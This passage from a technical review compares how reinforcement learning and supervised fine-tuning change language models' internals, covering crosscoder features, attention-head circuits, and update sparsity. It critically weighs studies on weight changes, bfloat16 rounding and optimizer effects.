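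Two separate crosscoders can't show whether SFT and RL added the same features, because each learns its own dictionary. Feature 2026 in one has nothing to do with feature 2026 in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a crosscoder on all three models at once. It works like a two-model crosscoder but keeps three directions for each feature, one per model. Their Model Attribution Score (MAS) is each model's share of the total size of those directions:

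MAS_RL = ‖d_RL‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_SFT‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

The scores for the base and the SFT copy have the same denominator, so the three scores add up to 1. A feature with sizes 0.2, 1.6 and 0.2 in the base, SFT and RL models scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and belongs mainly to the SFT model. A feature that all three share equally scores one third for each model. A feature that both kinds of training added equally scores 0, 0.5 and 0.5, a pattern that no pairwise score could show.

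For both Qwen bases, many features scored high for the SFT model and far fewer did for the RL model, as in the pairwise comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed this pattern in that comparison.

This contrast is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The crosscoders use the sparsity penalty that can make a shared concept look new, and this error may be more common for SFT if SFT strengthens existing concepts more. The choice of text may also have made SFT features easier to find. Half of the 400 million tokens were reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which is closer to what the SFT copy learned to write than to what the RL copy writes. Any features that appear only in the RL copy's own style of answer would have had fewer chances to show up.

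### Early features and shifting features

To see when the features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved each model five times during training and trained a crosscoder on each saved copy and the base. At each point, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under SFT the lists overlapped heavily, so most of the distinctive features appeared early and stayed. Under RL, consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that RL keeps reordering which features matter, and suggest that this may relate to its better generalization.

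A simpler explanation for the RL result is that noise in training the crosscoders may have reshuffled the list of top 50 features. The researchers themselves argue that separate crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, but they do not explain how they matched features across their five. Even with perfect matching, the list is stable only if those 50 features score clearly above the rest. SFT produces features with scores near 1, which would top the list every time. If nearly all of the RL copy's features score around 0.5, tiny differences decide which ones make the list, and training noise could change it completely. The overlap between lists would then rise late in training, as it did, once a few features had moved clearly away from the rest. Training several crosscoders on the same saved copy would show how much of the turnover is noise.

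### The "generalization" features

Shi and colleagues next looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. For each of the five non-mathematical tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL copy got right. They measured each feature's strength in both models at the last token of the question, averaged the difference, and kept features that scored at least 20% of the highest score for that test. Some of the lists overlapped by 80% or more. They call the features that appeared on every list, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, generalization-controlling features.

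They then set those features to zero in the RL copy and forced each one to a strength of 3.0 in the base model. They ran both interventions only on questions of the kind used to find the features, so the RL copy started at 100% correct and the base model at 0%. They also tried two benchmarks that played no part in choosing the features, LogiQA (logic) and PIQA (everyday physics). The last column of the table is the gain a base model would make on these questions by picking an option at random.

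| Test | Loss in RL copy, 4B / 7B | Gain in base, 4B / 7B | Gain from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 / 21.9 | 36.3 / 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 / 24.4 | 36.0 / 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 / 23.8 | 21.2 / 14.3 | 20 to 25 |
| SciQ | 14.0 / 44.4 | 38.0 / 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 / 20.0 | 33.3 / 40.0 | about 25 |
| LogiQA | 24.5 / 24.0 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 17.6 / 11.8 | 28.2 / 32.9 | 50 |

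These gains are less impressive than they look because the base model had answered every one of these questions wrong, so changing its answers could only help. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of them right, and one that picks at random among the three options it hadn't chosen gets a third. Only about half of the 14 gains are above the guessing rate. On the two tests not used to select the features, the gains are either about equal to that rate or well below it.

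Guessing is only a rough benchmark, though. A push that changes only some answers could have a real effect and still gain less than 25%. A push that contains no useful information could also gain more than a third. Qwen2.5-7B answers 86.9% of SciQ questions correctly, and when it is wrong, the right answer is probably often its second choice. A random push would then produce the right answer more than a third of the time, which may be why SciQ shows the largest gain.

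The losses have the opposite problem, since the RL copy had every question right and any damage could only lower its score. Most overall scores differ little, so many of these questions were probably close calls for both models, and close calls are the easiest to flip.

The experiments also need a control with random features, in which 50 or 16 others that are about as active are zeroed or forced to 3.0 in the same way. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports one. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, included a similar control. It steered a model along 50 random directions per layer, scaled to the strength of real features. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features.

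The control matters because an intervention can improve a score for reasons unrelated to what the chosen feature represents. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had learned by RL to call software tools. They used a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for the base model and part for the RL-trained model. Amplifying one feature reserved for the RL-trained model raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. That doesn't show that RL put the skill there, because amplifying features that both models share had similar effects. Five shared features raised the share by 47.5 points and 38 raised it by 62.5, and with only 40 prompts per test, the margins of error overlap. Even running the model's activations through the crosscoder and back, which can only lose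 information, raised the share from 19% to 50.1% on average.

Shi and colleagues also don't report how amplifying the features affects questions the base model already answered correctly. If 5% of SciQ questions are answered correctly only by the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B, fixing 55.6% of them would add 2.8 points to the base model's score. But if amplification also made just 4% of the already correct answers wrong, the base model would lose 3.5 points, more than it gained. Scoring it on the whole test with and without amplification would show whether amplification helps overall.

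The high overlap between tests may also arise simply because RL changed how the model processes the end of a multiple-choice question, whatever the subject. The features are those that differ between the two models at that point. Measuring the same difference on questions that both models answer correctly would show whether the features are related to generalization. The intervention suggests that the RL copy's extra correct answers depend partly on these features, but it doesn't establish that they are a general mechanism, and no experiment tested them on mathematics, the subject of the training.

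### Attention heads that come and go

Another way to compare the two kinds of training is to ask which attention heads a model relies on. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced circuits, the parts of a network that contribute most to a particular output, in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct before and after reasoning training. For each connection from one component to a later one, they estimated how much the signal it carries affects the model's predictions:

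score = (signal on normal text − signal on altered text) × average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. If the signal differs by 0.2 and the average gradient is 3, the connection scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, pruned the weak ones, and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

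On problems from the 2024 AIME, the starting model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation by DeepSeek added 32, and the group's own SFT on reasoning traces added 34. GRPO added only 19 on the same data as SFT and 20 on grade-school problems. About half of the SFT heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them remained until the end of training. The GRPO heads appeared and disappeared during training, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

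This agrees with Shi and colleagues that imitation changes more and that its changes settle early. The agreement is useful evidence because this method doesn't use a crosscoder and so can't share its faults. The one exception was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO recruited many more heads after step 500, in a pattern that looked more like SFT. Park and colleagues suspect that this model was so weak at mathematics that RL had to build broader skills. If so, RL changes a model's internals little only when the base model is already competent, which would fit Gandhi and colleagues' finding that the small Llama gained much less from RL than Qwen did.

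"Emergent" may be too strong a word, though. A head counts as emergent when its score crosses a threshold, but it may have been useful before then. When Park and colleagues switched off the heads that emerged under SFT, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 56.0% to 0.1%. The 56.0% is the starting model's score, so they appear to have run this test on the model before SFT. If so, that model already depended on those heads.

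Their other interventions are hard to interpret. If a head supports a reasoning skill, strengthening it should raise scores and removing it should lower them. Strengthening the GRPO heads in the starting model by 30% did raise its MATH score, from 56.0% to 60.2%, but halving their strength raised it further, to 63.0%. Both changes cut its AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems solved to one. In the distilled 7B model, switching off the emergent heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

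The circuits may also partly reflect writing style. Park and colleagues built each one from answers typical of that kind of model, and the reasoning models' answers opened with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may just handle that style.

### Do the base model's circuits survive?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured how much of a model's original circuit remains after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with short answers and no long reasoning. They defined the circuit as the attention heads that change the answer when their activations are replaced with ones from an altered question, and found these heads by learning an on/off switch for each one. The starting model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52%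 of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296, including 68%.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because each circuit takes up about half of the network. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average (265 / 576), and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original is barely above chance, while the RL circuit's is 17 points above. Either SFT rearranged nearly the whole circuit or the method gives unstable results. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show which.

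The comparison is complicated by the fact that the RL run started from the SFT model, not the original. To end up closer to the original circuit, RL would have to undo some of what SFT did. That is possible, but it is a different claim from saying that RL preserves what is already in the model. The RL model's output probabilities had also moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had. The token-level pattern in Venhoff and colleagues' pairs was the reverse, with the RL-trained models disagreeing with their bases less often.

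*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also examines RL on top of SFT, using four pairs of 7B models. The researchers scored every connection between layers' components with a gradient method similar to Park's, on mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. In the three pairs that used PPO or GRPO, the connections generally became stronger on average, and importance spread more evenly across them. For DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model, on the longest stretch of text they tested, average strength rose by about 7%, and kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate, fell from 303 to 189. The fourth pair used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers instead of fresh attempts, and showed no clear rise in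 strength.

Park and colleagues found that SFT added heads to the circuit, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that it left fewer. Both found that SFT moves the circuit further from where it started than RL does. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL can still slightly change a great many connections, which a count of new features or heads would miss.

### Reward, learning rate or borrowed text

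The RL and SFT runs in these comparisons differ in three ways, including the reward and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate in the experiments of Shi and colleagues (0.00005 against 0.000001) and 40 times the RL rate in the main experiments of Park and colleagues. Low rates are normal for RL, which can become unstable at higher ones, so the comparisons reflect common practice. But SFT might also produce few new features if its learning rate were 50 times lower.

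Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, reduced this problem by using similar settings for GRPO and SFT, with the same model and the same mathematics problems. GRPO brought small gains in mathematics and slightly worse results on tests of general knowledge, and SFT brought larger gains and larger losses. So the learning rate alone doesn't seem to explain the gap between the methods, at least in the models' capabilities. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that their SFT copies gained less in mathematics than their RL copies. According to the literature review in *Capsule Lens* (2026), how well SFT generalizes depends on the optimization settings, the mix of data and the model's ability, which may explain why such comparisons give different results.

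Other training methods can also reuse a model's existing components. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which ordinary fine-tuning strengthened a circuit the model already had, or in which SFT and DPO improved a model's use of context largely through existing components. The difference in the Qwen experiments may therefore come more from imitating a stronger model's long solutions than from imitation itself.

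Rejection-sampling fine-tuning provides a control for that. The model writes its own attempts, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as in ordinary SFT. The text is then the model's own, as in RL, but training does not penalize wrong attempts. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this method with GRPO on the same problems. GRPO reached 77.8% on 300 test questions, 10.9 points more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a single round of which did not improve on the base model. The study measured accuracy, not features. Training a crosscoder on the base model and these two trained models would show whether SFT still adds many features when the text comes from the model itself. If it added few, the extra features in distilled models would come mostly from the teacher's text.

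## How many of a model's weights does reinforcement learning change?

RL leaves far more of a model's weights unchanged than SFT does. In released models, between about 36% and 92% of weights have the same stored value before and after RL, compared with usually less than 20% after SFT. SFT also changed more in the comparisons of features and attention heads. The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on how long training lasted and on how close two numbers must be to count as equal. The 14% that changed in R1-Zero amounts to about 94 billion weights, more than a 70B model contains.

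### Counting the unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the fraction of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

Update sparsity is the share of weights that stay unchanged, so if 2 weights out of 10 change, it is 80%. It describes the update, and the trained model can have as many non-zero weights as before. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged in the ten released models they list.

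Six of the ten learned from stored answers, using DPO or similar methods, which is not how developers train reasoning models by RL. The other four learned from their own attempts, and the share of their weights that RL left unchanged ranged from 68.5% for DeepSeekMath-7B to 86.0% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, while the other three went through SFT first. The researchers also compared three models before and after SFT, and found that it left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

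They attribute the difference mainly to training on text close to what the model itself would write. But Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that, in distillation, the learning rate mattered far more than which model wrote the text.

Update sparsity measures how many weights change, but not by how much. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports both. RL changed about 20% of weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for SFT. The length of the whole update (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) averaged about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT.

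### Changes in every layer, at nearly full rank

RL's changes are spread across the model's layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix, except in layer normalisation, a set of small rescaling components that hardly changed. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that RL made few changes in 7B models to the table that turns tokens into vectors and the output layer that turns vectors back into token scores, whereas SFT changed the output layer considerably. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that reproducing a model's RL training would require updates in all layers. That may be right, but finding changes in every layer doesn't show that they all affect the model's behaviour.

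The changes to each matrix are also close to full rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none can be built by scaling and adding the others. A sparse update can still have the highest possible rank. Suppose training changes a matrix of 4 × 4 weights by these amounts:

(0, 0.1, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0, 0.1)
(0.1, 0, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0.1, 0)

Twelve of the 16 weights are unchanged, so the update sparsity is 75%. But no row of the update is a linear combination of the others, so its rank is 4, the maximum. If training had instead added 0.1 to all 16 weights, the sparsity would be zero, and the rank would be only 1 because every row of the update would be the same.

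Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the updates in four models, and it averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. This is less informative than it sounds, because an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can reach full rank with just 4,096 changed entries, or 0.02% of the total. Changing 5% to 30% of the weights in scattered positions would therefore almost guarantee full rank. The result does rule out an update made only of a few simple patterns.

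Rank also counts a barely noticeable direction of change the same as a dominant one. Stable rank corrects for this by dividing the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions by the square of the largest strength. An update with four directions of strength 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) measured the stable rank of updates to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B during further distillation on text that the model itself wrote. The median stayed between 6 and 7, while ordinary SFT on the same model reached 27.6. RL updates may be similarly concentrated even if they have nearly full rank, but this measurement concerns distillation.

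### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues next asked whether the unchanged weights played any part in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They listed the weights that had changed and returned to the starting model. Then they repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied each weight's gradient by a mask:

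m = 1 if the weight changed in the full run, and 0 if it did not

A weight with m = 0 therefore kept its starting value. The masked model solved 72.2% of the MATH500 problems and the fully trained one 69.8%. They did equally well on the easiest problems, but on the hardest the masked model solved 45.5% and the fully trained one 40.3%. The overall difference is 12 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that freezing the m = 0 weights did no harm. A repeat with DPO on a different model gave a similar result, with averages of 41.9% and 40.3% over five tests.

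The final weights also matched within the tolerance of 0.00001 for 90.5% of weights in the PRIME experiment and 94.0% in the DPO experiment. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them matched. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two runs in each experiment produce nearly identical models.

However, most of this agreement was guaranteed, because the full run hadn't changed the weights outside the mask and the masked run couldn't change them. Those weights made up about 80% of the model in a PRIME run that the researchers analysed in detail. If the share was the same here, only about 10.5 of the remaining 20 percentage points matched, so roughly half of the retrained weights ended at different values in the two runs.

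The perfect match at 0.0001 is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights RL had moved by more than that. A typical weight has a size of about 0.01, and the nearest values that can be stored are only 0.00006 away, so a weight that RL had moved by one step would still match its starting value at this tolerance.

The researchers also chose the mask after seeing the full run, so the method can't save any training by itself, and the second run benefits from information about how the first one ended. The result also doesn't show that these particular weights are special, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) matched full RL on small Qwen models by training a random 1% of the weights.

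### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If RL draws on something already in the base model, we might expect separate runs from the same starting point to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues measured overlap as the share of one run's changed weights that another run also changed. The overlap expected by chance is the share of all weights that the other run changed.

| What differed between runs A and B | Share of A's changes also in B (chance) | Share of B's changes also in A (chance) |
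|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The two columns differ when one run changed many more weights than the other. Overlap was 1.6 to 2.6 times the chance level, so the starting model influences which weights change. But even when only the random seed differed, about 40% of the weights that one run changed did not change in the other. Nearly all of these runs used DPO. The PRIME model in the last row is the only one trained on its own attempts.

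Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, provide better evidence about RL for reasoning. They compared five models trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both runs in a pair changed divided by the number that at least one changed. In the layer they report in detail, the overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the type of matrix, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The gap is clear but modest. Because the starting model had already been distilled, the result doesn't show how much RL runs from a pretrained base would overlap.

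Two runs can also change the same weights in different ways. If one run changes four weights by (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and another by (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), the overlap is complete, but the cosine similarity is zero because the updates point in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared two RL runs from the same distilled 1.5B model, and two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in both cases found cosine similarities close to zero in nearly all layers. Merging two RL-trained 7B models gave lower GSM8K accuracy than the two had on average, whereas merging two SFT models gave higher accuracy than their average. RL runs seem to change many of the same weights without reaching the same solution.

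### What a fixed tolerance misses

Most of these figures ignore changes of 0.00001 or less. This rule causes errors because of how the models store their weights. The usual format, bfloat16, uses 16 bits per number and can represent only 128 values between one power of 2 and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values shrink as the numbers get smaller. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and about 0.0000000075 around 0.000001.

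Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The fixed rule counts it as unchanged, although it has doubled and passed through more than 130 stored values. Such errors can occur only in weights smaller than about 0.002, where neighbouring stored values are less than 0.00001 apart. The effect of these errors depends on how many such weights a model has.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count for twelve models with stricter tolerances. The table shows the models trained on their own attempts.

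| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not reported |

The strict tolerance barely affects the first two models, but it lowers the figure for the third by 28 points. The three largest drops among the twelve models were all in those built on Mistral-7B, which probably has more very small weights. At the strict tolerance, the figures for the twelve models range from 50% to 88%. R1-Zero's 86% may therefore be too high, but nobody has reported by how much.

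Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

|w_after − w_before| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w_before|, |w_after|)

Two different neighbouring values in bfloat16 always differ by more than about 0.4% of their size. A weight can therefore pass this test only if its stored value is exactly the same. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. These are some of the pairs they measured:

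| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | Long RL on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL after SFT | 69.5% |
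| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL only | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B (SFT) | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B (RL) | RL only | 68.3% |

The Qwen3-14B pair is the fairest comparison, because the SFT and RL versions started from the same base and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. SFT changed about 81% of the weights and RL about 32%. The lowest figures for RL all come from runs that started from the same small distilled model, so they may be weak evidence about RL on a pretrained base. In the table, RL applied directly to a base changed 20% to 32% of the weights.

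Measurements still disagree even for identical pairs of models. Wu and colleagues kept the fixed tolerance and measured 77.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, about 24 points more than Zhu and colleagues. Small weights can't easily explain the gap, because Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that only 5% of the weights in the closely related Qwen2.5-1.5B are smaller than 0.0016. The two groups may have read the files in different number formats or included different parts of the model.

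Wu and colleagues' list also contains an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 46.5% unchanged. SFT usually changes more weights than RL, but the ranges overlap, so update sparsity alone isn't enough to tell which method was used to train a model.

### Longer training changes more weights

Engineers who run RL across many machines often quote a much higher share of unchanged weights, around 99%. That figure is for a single training step, whereas the figures above compare a model before and after the whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky measured it in five models with up to 7 billion weights. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that at least 98% were unchanged in models with up to 671 billion. They also found that over 99% of the weights changed at each step in the more precise 32-bit copy that the training software keeps, so "unchanged" means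 only that any change was too small to survive rounding to bfloat16.

Reinforcement learning tends to change the same weights repeatedly. In a 30B model, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one. If each step instead changed 1% of the weights chosen at random, only about 2% would be untouched after 400 steps (0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, 72% of weights never changed, 8% changed but ended at their starting value, and 20% ended at a different value.

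In that run, sparsity fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps matters mostly early on, and point out that R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps and still left 86% of its weights unchanged. That comparison is weak, because R1-Zero is nearly a hundred times larger and, within a family of models, the larger ones tended to have sparser updates. Wu and colleagues found that sparsity kept declining during PPO training of a 1B model and a 4B model, while accuracy fluctuated.

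The ProRL models were trained for more than 3,000 steps from the same distilled 1.5B model as DeepScaleR, and only 38.4% of the weights were unchanged in the first version and 36.3% in the second. Longer training may not be the only reason so many weights changed, since ProRL trained on code, science, logic puzzles and instructions as well as mathematics, and each subject could require changes to different weights. Still, most of the weights changed in these runs, so RL doesn't always adjust only a small part of a model.

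## Why are the changes sparse, and do the changed weights form a special subnetwork?

Most weights look unchanged after RL mainly because it moves them in steps too small for the usual number format to record. When researchers raised the learning rate or stored the weights more precisely, most of the sparsity disappeared. The text the model trains on, the structure of its pretrained weights and its sensitivity to each weight help explain why the movements stay small and which weights visibly change. The changed weights probably don't form a special subnetwork. On some small models, RL worked as well when it could change only a random 1% of the weights as when it could change all of them, although this required a learning rate 100 times higher than usual.

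### Training on the model's own text

Mukherjee and colleagues think the changes are sparse mainly because RL trains on text already familiar to the model. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token with probability 0.95 gets a push proportional to 0.05, compared with 0.98 for a token with probability 0.02. A model gives high probability to most tokens in its own text, so the pushes are usually weak.

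They compared SFT with DPO, which learns from stored answers, on both familiar and foreign text to separate the effect of the text from that of the training method.

| Model | Training | Text | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT, one round | The model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT, repeated rounds | The model's own correct answers | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | Foreign to the model | 6.8% |
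| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | Foreign to the model | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | Foreign to the model | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | Familiar from earlier SFT | 81.4% |

SFT made sparse changes on familiar text and DPO made dense ones on unfamiliar text, so the text seems to matter more than the method. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because Mukherjee and colleagues used some public models to limit the cost of training, and the learning rate and training length may differ between rows. The 91.2% could also partly reflect a run in which the model learned little.

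The same group tested two techniques meant to keep a model close to its starting point: a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Neither had much effect on how many weights changed. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide evidence that training on a model's own text keeps its behaviour close to the original. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. GRPO matched SFT on the new tasks while shifting the output probabilities much less. To find the cause, they compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's own answers and whether they penalised wrong ones. Methods that used the model's own answers caused smaller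 shifts, whether or not they penalised wrong ones.

Weak pushes can't be the whole explanation for unchanged weights, because of the way Adam works. Adam is the algorithm that nearly all these projects use to turn gradients into updates, usually in a variant called AdamW. For each weight it computes

step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 0.00001 both move by about η at every step, since the division removes the difference in size. This may be why clipping had so little effect. What Adam doesn't remove is inconsistency. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the steps partly cancel.

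### Steps too small to store

Suppose a weight is 0.02. In bfloat16, the neighbouring values are about 0.00012 away. A typical RL step of 0.000003 would take the weight to 0.020003, which rounds back to the same stored value. The training software also keeps a 32-bit (float32) copy of the weight, where these small steps add up. The bfloat16 value changes only when the total movement passes half the gap, or about 0.00006, which takes some 20 steps in the same direction.

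If the steps point in random directions, the weight's distance from its starting value grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 400 steps, it would typically have moved about 20 steps' worth, or 0.00006, which is just about enough to change the stored value. If all 400 steps pointed the same way, it would have moved 0.0012 and passed through about ten stored values.

There is some evidence that RL is closer to the first case and SFT to the second. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones and found a cosine similarity of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. The paper uses this to argue that averaging past gradients helps little in RL, and does not connect it to sparsity. But it suggests that steps cancel more in RL, which would leave more weights unchanged than in SFT even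 at the same learning rate.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each RL step, so missing gradients can't explain why so few stored values change. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, an ordinary Adam step can therefore change only weights smaller than about 0.0008. Even the largest possible step, about ten times the learning rate, can change only weights smaller than about 0.008. From the sizes of the weights alone, Miahi and Belilovsky predicted that 95% to 98% would stay the same in one step.

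Two experiments confirm that rounding causes most of the sparsity. The sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues report that the same happened when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights in float32, though the model's performance didn't improve. Near 0.02, neighbouring float32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so a step of 0.000003 passes about 1,600 of them. RL therefore moves nearly all the weights, and the small subnetwork appears when the moves are rounded to 16 bits.

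Developers can't avoid the problem by using much larger steps. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. *AuroraRL* (2026), which trained 4B and 8B models at a learning rate of 0.000001, attributes the sparsity of each step to the low learning rate, rounding, KL limits and gradient clipping. Tests by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the last two matter little.

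Rounding affects SFT in the same way. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), whose experiments include SFT on Llama-3.2-1B, reports that the share of weights that change grows with the learning rate. Since SFT usually runs at a much higher learning rate than RL, the learning rate probably explains part of the difference in sparsity between them. The distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues also suggest this.

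### The optimizer's contribution

Adam moves weights with tiny gradients as far as weights with big gradients, which should make updates less sparse. To test this, *Do We Need Adam?* compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so smaller gradients produce smaller steps. It also tested two algorithms that each keep only one of Adam's two components, either momentum (a running average of past gradients) or adaptive steps (scaled to each weight's gradient size). The results below are for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics.

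| Optimizer | Momentum | Adaptive steps | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 69.5% | 91.3% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 71.1% | 86.5% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 67.3% | 99.99% |
| SGD | No | No | 70.0% | 99.99% |

The two algorithms without adaptive steps changed almost no weights. AdamW changed about 700 million of the model's 8 billion weights, while SGD changed only about 800,000 and reached about the same accuracy, so most of the weights AdamW changed probably didn't need to change. When RL used a wider set of 260 puzzle and programming environments, SGD left 99.8% of a 1.7B model's weights unchanged after 500 steps, compared with 86.7% for AdamW.

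Two details of the method make the contrast less striking. The researchers again ignored changes of 0.00001 or less, so the figures may leave out many small weights that SGD altered. Qwen3-8B had also gone through reasoning training before this RL began, so it may have had little left to learn with either optimizer.

### Three gates

Rounding explains why small movements don't show up in the stored weights, but not why only some weights move far enough to register. Zhu and colleagues propose a three-part explanation and call the parts gates.

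**The KL anchor.** Each RL step can change the model's output probabilities only a little. Some algorithms add a penalty for this, and those in the PPO family also limit how far the probability of a sampled token can usefully rise or fall in one update. If a step can change the outputs by at most K, measured as KL divergence, then for a single weight

½ × F × Δ² ≤ K (approximately)

where Δ is the change in the weight and F measures how sensitive the outputs are to it. With K = 0.001, a sensitive weight with F = 10 can move by at most 0.014, while a less sensitive one with F = 0.1 can move by 0.14.

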